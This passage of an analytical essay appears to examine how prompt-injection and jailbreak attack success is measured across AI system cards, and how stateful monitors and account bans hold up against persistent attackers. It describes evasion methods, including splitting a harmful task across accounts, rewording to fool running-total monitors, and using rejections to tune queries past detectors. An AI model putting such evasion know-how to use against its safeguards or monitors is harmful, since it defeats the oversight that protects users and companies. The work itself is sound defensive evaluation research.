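The success rate per attempt doesn't show how successes are spread across scenarios. Opus 5's rates were almost the same in the coding and computer-use tests, at 0.56% and 0.54%. In the coding test, about 45 successes in 8,000 attempts fell across 13 of the 40 scenarios. In the computer-use test, about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts all fell in one of the 14 scenarios. Attacks on that scenario worked 7.5% of the time, and all 2,600 attempts on the other 13 failed. A company whose agent did that task would have a serious problem,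 while companies whose agents did the other tasks might see no successful attacks of this kind.

The two rates can also move in opposite directions. For Opus 4.8 on computer use, switching on the safeguards lowered the ASR per attempt from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of scenarios broken rose from 7 to 8. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 attributes the rise to one scenario that went from 0 successes in 200 attempts to 1. With only 14 scenarios, one success in a previously unbroken scenario raises the ASR over scenarios by 7.1 percentage points.

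The earlier cards label the rate per attempt "1 attempt", which is slightly misleading. One of the Opus 4.5 tests had a rate of 0.71% across 14 scenarios, which is too low to come from a single try at each. The Opus 5 card repeats the 7.03% for Opus 4.8 on coding and defines it as the share of all attempts that succeeded. If an attacker improves over its 200 attempts, its first attempt will succeed less often than this average suggests.

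### When a stronger attacker followed a clean result

In Anthropic's original computer-use tests, Shade attacked Opus 4.5 with extended thinking 200 times in each scenario and never succeeded, even without safeguards. The percentages in the system card are consistent with 14 scenarios, which would mean 2,800 failed attempts. By the rule of three, the attack success rate per attempt would then be below about 0.1%. Anthropic later obtained a stronger version of Shade from Gray Swan. Against the same model with the same settings, 28.0% of its attempts succeeded, and it succeeded at least once in 78.6% of the scenarios.

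In coding tests, Opus 4.6 blocked every attack, with and without extended thinking or safeguards. The existing version of Shade could no longer break the latest models, so Gray Swan and Anthropic trained a new attacker against Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. With extended thinking on and no safeguards, the new attacker succeeded in 60.0% of scenarios against Opus 4.7 and 57.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not publish a new score for Opus 4.6, so we don't know how often the new attacker would succeed against it.

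The browser test became too easy as well. The attack success rate against Opus 4.8 was near zero on the automated version, so professional red-teamers wrote new attacks for more complex websites. These attacks succeeded in 62.8% of scenarios against Opus 4.8 without safeguards.

Anthropic deserves credit for replacing tests that its models had begun to pass easily and for publishing the worse results. But changing the tests makes it hard to judge progress from one system card to the next, and a low attack success rate may reflect outdated attacks. This is a concern for Opus 5 because the attackers in several of its tests, whether people or programs, had prepared their attacks on older models. Gray Swan's coding attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios, but against Opus 5's predecessors. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are easier to compare on IPI because both faced the same pool of attacks, but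 the comparison shows only that Opus 5 resists those attacks better.

People did attack Opus 4.8 directly in a week-long competition with 12 scenarios. Gray Swan hid the models' identities and accepted at most one successful attack per person for each scenario and model. Unlike in Nasr and colleagues' competition, contestants could not raise the ASR by resubmitting an attack that worked. Anthropic was still preparing the equivalent competition for Opus 5 when it published that model's card.

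### No successes in 129 browser scenarios

Opus 5's best result is in the browser test, where no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios with a safeguard called auto mode switched on. In auto mode, probes inspect material from websites and other tools before the model acts on it, and a classifier blocks dangerous actions. Without these safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios with extended thinking and 15 without it.

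Each scenario received ten attempts, or 1,290 in all. Anthropic ran the test with and without extended thinking and got zero both times, but the second run used the same scenarios. For the share of scenarios that such attacks can break, the sample size is therefore 129:

$$1-0.05^{1/129} = 2.3\%.$$

Up to 2.3% of similar scenarios could still break within ten attempts of this kind. The bound is higher for weaknesses that an attacker can exploit only occasionally. If an attack has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt, all ten attempts fail 60% of the time, so up to 5.7% of scenarios could have such a weakness. At a 1% chance per attempt, up to 24% could. The calculation assumes that the scenarios are independent, which is generous because one group of red-teamers probably wrote the whole set.

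The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Red-teamers developed these against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then used them on other models. Opus 4.8's results without safeguards are identical in its own card and in Opus 5's, so the attacks seem not to have changed. A persistent attacker would look for something that gets past Opus 5 and both layers of auto mode, but nobody did that in this test. The results don't support a claim as strong as The Decoder's title, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

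Anthropic's browser agent Claude Cowork always uses the probes, even with auto mode off. Neither of the two settings in the published comparison has the probes on and auto mode off, so a user with auto mode off can't tell from it whether their risk is closer to 0 or to 11 scenarios out of 129.

An earlier browser result is even harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that new safeguards reduced the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. The attacker had 100 attempts per scenario, but the 1.4% is a share of the individual attacks the model encountered. The attacker could therefore have succeeded in anywhere from 1.4% to 76% of scenarios.

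### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the attack model that the company uses to test prompt injection. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play against several defending models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red was rewarded for causing a genuine failure, and the defenders for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI then used it to generate training material for GPT-5.6.

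In a copy of Gray Swan's injection competition, GPT-Red broke 84% of scenarios on GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. This may be evidence that automated attackers have overtaken human ones, but OpenAI doesn't report how many people took part or how many attempts either side made. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, people broke 35% of scenarios even on the most resistant model, so the 13% may come from a much smaller human effort or a different way of counting.

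OpenAI added GPT-Red's results to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) in August 2026. GPT-Red adapts its attacks to the target but controls only one message in the final attack. The test description mentions no added safeguards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports an attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol of 0.05% for direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and 3.77% for indirect attacks.

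Both figures are successes divided by all attempts, so they can't be compared with an ASR calculated over scenarios. With 100 attempts per scenario, an average of 3.77% could mean that GPT-Red broke anywhere from 3.77% to 98% of the scenarios. The Decoder suggests that over hundreds or thousands of attempts the result would be similar to Opus 4.5's. That may be true, but the average isn't enough to establish it.

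Whether Sol or Opus 5 looks safer depends on which measure is used for Opus 5. In the coding test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 32.5% of scenarios but 0.56% of attempts. Sol's rate per attempt is 3.77%. Sol therefore looks nearly nine times as safe by the first figure, and Opus 5 looks nearly seven times as safe by the second. Only the second comparison uses the same measure for both models, and it still involves different attackers, tasks and judges.

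In its IPI tests, Anthropic replayed the same attacks against Sol and Opus 5. A single attempt succeeded against Sol 3.1% of the time, and 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time, ten times the rate for Opus 5. If each attempt had an independent 3.1% chance of success, 15 attempts would have succeeded against Sol 38% of the time, so its weaknesses are also concentrated in some scenarios. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and its competitors' models as the public uses them, possibly with safeguards, which would, if anything, have favoured the competitors.

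The same benchmark contradicts GPT-Red on the order of OpenAI's three models:

| Model | GPT-Red, indirect attacks: ASR per attempt | IPI: ASR within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna appears safest in one test and weakest in the other. The tests used different measures, which could explain some of this if Luna's failures under GPT-Red were spread over more scenarios. But the attacks differed too, and OpenAI had trained all three models to resist GPT-Red. Luna was also easier to break than Terra with Yin and colleagues' attacker, which was not used in that training.

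That training makes GPT-Red's low success rates hard to generalise. OpenAI held the test scenarios out of training, but the models had already learned to resist this attacker. A fixed set of known attacks on search and function-calling tools succeeded against Sol 9.0% of the time, more than twice GPT-Red's 3.77%. The scenarios differed, so this doesn't prove that GPT-Red is the weaker attacker, but a company shouldn't treat its success rate as an upper limit.

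OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's ASR against the model was 0.21% for indirect attacks, down from 3.77%, and 0.01% for direct attacks. OpenAI had again used the GPT-Red approach in training. At an average ASR of 0.21%, an attacker with 100 attempts per scenario could break up to 19% of scenarios.

OpenAI's jailbreak tests in the same card are closer to what readers need. In one, an attacking program adapts over several messages, and OpenAI plots how often the model withstands a given number of attempts. The attackers also differed from those OpenAI used in training. A similar plot for GPT-Red would show whether the remaining injections are concentrated in a few scenarios.

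### What a report on repeated attacks should state

These cards omit different details, and each omission changes what a percentage means. A readable report would include at least the following:

| Detail | What to state | Example from the system cards |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | How many there were, how the testers chose them, and how many broke | One success among 14 scenarios moved Opus 4.8's ASR by 7.1 points |
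| Budget | Attempts per scenario, including practice elsewhere | GPT-Red practised on a simulated vending-machine agent before attacking the real one |
| Feedback | Whether the attacker saw replies, actions, scores or nothing | GPT-Red could watch the simulated agent's tool calls |
| Attacker's knowledge | Which model and safeguards the attacker prepared for, and whether the model had trained on its attacks | Red-teamers wrote the browser attacks for Opus 4.7, not for Opus 5 with auto mode |
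| Judge | Who or what decided that an attack had succeeded, and how often it was wrong | Anthropic used Claude Haiku 4.5 in an early browser test and warned of false positives; later tests used a program |
| Curve | ASR over scenarios at several budgets, and the ASR per attempt | ART had results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts; GPT-Red's have only an average |

The most useful addition would be the number of successes in each scenario, because readers could then calculate the ASR for any smaller number of attempts. They can already do this for Opus 5's computer-use result, because all 15 successes came from one scenario. Ten attempts picked at random from the 200 on that scenario would include a success about 55% of the time. If Shade didn't improve over the 200 attempts, the ASR averaged over the 14 scenarios is 0.54% at one attempt, about 3.9% at 10 and 7.1% at 100. The same calculation isn't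 possible for the coding result, because its 45 successes could be divided among the 13 scenarios in many ways.

The e-mail company could report its own test in the same format. The attacker received no feedback. Each scenario had five wordings, so the curve would show a success rate of zero for one to five attempts and no data beyond that. The company would also have to name its judge and state whether the people who wrote the attacks knew about the filter.

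## When does an attacker in the real world get only one attempt?

Someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum may give up when it fails, and someone who hides instructions in a web page may never learn whether an agent followed them. A one-shot test models these people reasonably well if its cases resemble what they send. It is a poor model of an attacker who practises somewhere else first, or who can keep going after losing a few accounts.

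### What a one-shot test does well

The e-mail company can rerun its 1,000 cases overnight whenever its supplier updates the model or somebody edits the filter. If an update raised the true success rate from zero to 0.5%, a run of 1,000 independent cases would contain at least one success more than 99% of the time. Each success would also identify an e-mail that the old version blocked. A search is worse for detecting such changes because its results can differ between two runs on an unchanged system. However, if the model blocks every case without the filter's help, the fixed set will not reveal that the filter has stopped working.

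Known attacks are worth testing because some of them still work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes some recent systems as vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks. Some harmful requests needed no jailbreak. There seem to be no good figures on what share of real attacks are copies of known ones, but a system that fails a test of known attacks is exposed to people with no skill.

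The one-shot rate applies best to planted text. Suppose 10,000 agents read a web page containing a hidden instruction, and its author gets no feedback. The author has made only one attempt, even though 10,000 agents read it. The expected number of victims is the one-shot success rate multiplied by the number of readers, so a rate of 0.3% would mean 30 expected victims. The success rate of an attacker who keeps searching for a working attack would overstate the danger, because nobody is revising the page. This calculation assumes that the author wrote the page without practising.

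### Practising on a copy

An attacker who has a copy of the system can run thousands of queries on it and then send the real target one e-mail. The target's log records only one attempt, so a limit on attempts has no effect.

Attackers of image classifiers have long worked this way. They train or borrow a substitute model, alter a picture until the substitute gets it wrong, and then submit that picture to the real service. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, tested this with a substitute trained on the same data as the target. The attack succeeded on 59% or 74% of the pictures, depending on the method, when any wrong label counted, and on 19% when the attacker needed one particular wrong label. An outsider who wants one confidential file is probably closer to the second case. The team also trained a second target on attacks made with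 other models. When any wrong label counted, this target misclassified attacked pictures about as often as untouched ones, so a defence against attacks built on a substitute is possible in some settings.

How closely the attacker can copy the e-mail agent depends on where the company got it. If a supplier sells the same agent to anyone, the attacker can become a customer, send hostile e-mails to their own mailbox and see how the agent responds. If the company wrote its own instructions and trained its own filter, the attacker may be able to copy only the underlying model. The attacker also has to guess the employee's request, the other mail in the inbox and the tools the agent can use. Dziemian and colleagues point out that a real attacker, unlike the contestants in the Gray Swan competition, would need separate reconnaissance to learn details such as tool names or the identifiers of particular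 e-mails. Some details are easy to guess. For example, an agent that answers mail must have a way to send it.

Private instructions are probably weak protection. When Nasr and colleagues attacked models defended only by extra instructions, they noticed no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the defence and without it. An attacker who practised on the bare model would therefore have a fair chance against the same model with private instructions. A private filter is a bigger obstacle, because an e-mail it blocks can't influence the model, and the attacker has no copy of the filter to search for gaps. The underlying model also matters, because attacks in the competition carried over well from robust models to weaker ones but rarely in the other direction.

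Partial secrecy may therefore lead an attacker to send several attacks instead of one. Suppose the attacker develops five attacks on an imperfect copy, and each has a 20% chance of working on the real agent. Sending them to five employees gives a 67% chance of at least one success if the outcomes are independent. If all five tend to succeed or fail together because they face the same private filter, the chance stays close to 20%. The company could measure this risk by having its testers develop attacks on a copy without the private parts, then deliver the best result once in each of its 200 scenarios.

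An attacker who practises through a commercial model's public interface sends every failed attempt to the model's provider, which could notice them even though the e-mail company can't. If the attacker practises on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, no provider sees the attempts.

### Detecting the search instead of the attack

An attacker who can't make a good copy of the system has to search on the live one, where each failure can have consequences. Chen and colleagues' main proposal was to detect that search. Programs that attack image classifiers usually submit long runs of nearly identical pictures, which ordinary customers rarely do. The researchers' detector converted each picture into a list of 256 numbers, with similar lists for similar-looking pictures, and compared it with the 50 most similar pictures from the same account. If the average distance was too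 small, the service closed the account.

One standard program, the Boundary Attack, still succeeded every time against the detector, but it took about 14,700 queries and triggered 288 detections, so its user would have needed almost as many accounts. Chen and colleagues then designed attacks to get round their own detector. The best of these, which disguised each picture before submitting it, succeeded 76% of the time, with an average of 13,400 queries and 97 detections.

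They also estimate the cost of avoiding detection altogether. Suppose the service stores an account's last 10,000 queries, and the attacker somehow knows when the next query will trigger a detection. The attacker can then send 10,000 harmless pictures to replace the stored queries before continuing. Doing this 97 times takes 970,000 queries, which would cost about $1,500 at the $1.50 per thousand that Google charged for image queries at the time. The same attack on an undefended service would cost $20.

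An attacker can learn about the detector from the bans themselves. The attacker doesn't know how the detector measures similarity, but can open an account, submit pictures and note which one gets the account closed. Chen and colleagues calculated that the most efficient version of this reveals about 5.6 bits per account, using about 68 queries. If the service waits to close the account until the account's query count reaches the next power of two, the maximum falls to 4.4 bits. But with that delay, an attacker who simply carries on attacking may need only half as many accounts. The team thought that learning the detector's behaviour this way would take thousands of accounts and was unlikely to work.

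*Blacklight* (2020) later criticised the detector for clearing its memory after each detection, which let most of an attack's queries through and left the service vulnerable to someone with many accounts. Blacklight's own defence compared queries across all accounts and rejected those that were too similar, so opening a new account no longer helped. Attacks that had worked on undefended classifiers succeeded 0% of the time against it.

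That result lasted until Feng, Fawaz and colleagues used the rejections to guide an attack, in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023). Their program first submitted pictures that differed by various amounts, to find out how different two had to be for the service to accept both. It then continued the attack with steps just large enough to be accepted. Against four defences, including Blacklight and the original detector, the best versions of the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time, and the success rate remained high when the team tried several changes to the defences. Attackers' success rate against Blacklight had previously stayed at 0% even when they disguised their queries, a method that Chen and colleagues had devised to evade such detectors. A defence can therefore stop one attack designed to evade it and still fail against another. *AdvQDet* (2024)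 has since proposed another detector for image queries.

### Related queries to language models

Similarity is harder to define for text, since two messages can share a purpose but few words. An attacker can also divide a harmful task among accounts so that each conversation looks harmless. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built such an attack for computer-security tasks. A monitor that examined one conversation at a time caught this attack only a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent attacks.

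Their own monitor groups conversations from different accounts by meaning. When a group has collected enough mildly suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations together and decides whether to refuse the latest request. With 100 ordinary conversations for every harmful one, this caught 65.8% of the attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of the ordinary conversations. The best single-conversation monitor caught 55% with the same rate of refusals in ordinary conversations. That rate amounts to 400 of the 27,200 ordinary conversations, more than the 272 harmful ones mixed in with them. The monitor did better with only ten ordinary conversations per harmful one, but a large public service would probably have far more than 100.

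Six red-teamers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, making more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user names. To the team's surprise, the monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. When red-teamers switched names and reused variants of an attack, the monitor flagged those variants more often as related attempts accumulated. This is encouraging evidence that persistence can work against an attacker. However, the red-teamers included some of the paper's authors. The red-teamers also found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could split one attack across several groups. The team revised the monitor in response, but acknowledges that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

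Monitoring a single conversation seems to work less well. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that scores each message for harmfulness and raises an alarm when the running total gets too high. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor raised no alarm in 2,220 of those (88%). Attackers who used role-play kept each message polite and built up the harmful meaning gradually, so each message added little to the total. The monitor raised an alarm less often in conversations with a successful jailbreak (12%) than in the others (15%). Some of the others were presumably failed attacks, where an alarm would have been correct, but a company would still have little reason to rely on this monitor.

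### What a hundred queries cost

Suppose an attack on a chatbot needs 100 queries, which is near the top of the range of medians that Nasr and colleagues reported for scenarios their search broke. The provider bans an account at its tenth flagged query, and the attacker continues from a new account with everything learned so far. If the provider flags a share $d$ of the attacker's queries, an account lasts for $10/d$ queries on average. The attack therefore uses up roughly

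$$\frac{100}{10/d} = 10d$$

accounts, and always at least one. The provider can never cost the attacker more than ten accounts in this way, however good its detection.

This assumes that a flagged query still gets a useful reply. If flagged queries return nothing the attacker can learn from, only the unflagged ones count towards the 100. The attacker then needs $100/(1-d)$ queries on average, of which $100d/(1-d)$ are flagged. The table gives the average number of accounts under each assumption, with invented prices of $1 for an account that needs only an e-mail address and $100 for one that needs proof of identity.

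| Share of queries flagged | Accounts, if flagged queries get a useful reply | Cost at $1 or $100 each | Accounts, if flagged queries reveal nothing | Cost at $1 or $100 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | $1.50 or $150 | 1.7 | $1.70 or $170 |
| 50% | 5.5 | $5.50 or $550 | 11 | $11 or $1,100 |
| 90% | 9.5 | $9.50 or $950 | 91 | $91 or $9,100 |
| 99% | 10 | $10 or $1,000 | 991 | $991 or $99,100 |

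Raising the price of an account raises the cost in every row proportionally. Better detection raises the cost substantially only when the provider also withholds useful replies. Increasing the detection rate from 90% to 99% then raises the cost elevenfold, but it adds only about 5% if flagged queries still get a useful answer. An attacker learns a little even from a bare refusal, as the attacks on image defences showed, so the true cost lies between the two.

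How much a rate limit slows an attacker also depends on the price of accounts. At 20 queries a day per account, 100 queries take five days with one account, or one day with five.

The provider can't be too strict without banning honest customers. If it wrongly flags one ordinary query in a thousand, an honest customer who makes 10,000 queries will get ten flags on average and could lose their account. The provider can let old flags expire, but then a patient attacker can wait for their own flags to expire.

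For the e-mail company, an "account" is a sender's address, and a new address costs almost nothing. Blocking senders would do little unless the company also treated mail from unknown addresses with more suspicion. An attacker who made the 100 queries on a copy needs only one address, so none of these costs apply.

### Whether the attacker's budget should count

Researchers disagree about how much any of this should matter when judging a defence. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, and they explicitly set aside how hard that was. They follow a long tradition in computer security of assuming that the attacker knows the design and has ample resources, so that a test measures the defence and not the attacker's limitations. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more computation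 than current technology can supply, as with modern encryption. In their view, a defence that falls to a cluster of ordinary processors in 24 hours doesn't qualify.

The opposing view is that almost every safeguard can be broken by someone, so it is more useful to ask who has the resources to break it. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, in every system it has tested, so asking only whether a system can be broken would not distinguish between them. But for two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to find such a jailbreak for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice to take far longer.

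The protection is uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute, puts the time needed to break safeguards at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and says open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of the safeguards against cyberattacks in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

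The 40-fold rise is only a rough comparison, because the expert in the 10-minute test found and applied a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour test required a new attack. Part of the difference therefore comes from work someone else had already done. If anyone publishes the seven-hour jailbreak, people who copy it may also need only minutes to break the stronger model.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, try to turn effort into an estimate of risk. Their hypothetical developer pays red-teamers to obtain answers to a set of dangerous requests and records how long each success takes. The developer doesn't actually ban them, because that would interrupt the search. It tells them when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty, which comes from a separate test of how long people take to get round the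 identity checks. The risk is then

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt,$$

where $a$ is the expected number of attempts to cause serious harm in a year, $D$ is the expected damage from each success, $p(t)$ is the chance that someone who spends time $t$ succeeds, and $f_T(t)$ describes how long such people are willing to persist. Safeguards lower the risk by stretching $p(t)$ over a longer time.

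For example, suppose a novice with an unprotected model makes 10 requests a day and has a 10% chance of success after 20 days. If getting the same 200 answers past the safeguards takes 60 extra days, the novice reaches that 10% chance only after 80 days. If half of novices would persist for 20 days but only one in twenty would persist for 80, the safeguards cut the number who reach a 10% chance of success by 90%.

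The method also accounts for copied jailbreaks. After release, the developer's red team keeps searching for jailbreaks, including on social media and black markets, and the developer updates the safeguards every day. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly became available to everyone, and the risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit. The paper allows one month for the developer to respond, so the response would come in time. But the three months depend on the example's parameters, which Clymer and colleagues call highly uncertain, and they describe the simulation as a toy model. They also warn that the argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm.

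An estimate of the effort needed to break a defence also depends on having tried a strong attacker, since a weak search can fail even against a weak defence. Nasr and colleagues' approach is therefore useful even to someone who cares only about effort, because the easiest known attack sets an upper limit on the effort a capable attacker needs. Their approach is the better standard for a researcher who claims that a defence works, but a company deciding whether to release a product also has to know how much effort an attack takes.

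Clymer and colleagues' argument is weakest for the e-mail company, since one successful e-mail is enough to steal the file. Effort can still deter some people. At $200 an hour, an expert who needed 10 minutes to break the agent would cost about $33, and one who needed seven hours would cost $1,400. The higher price would put off a prankster, but not a thief who expected to sell the file for $50,000.
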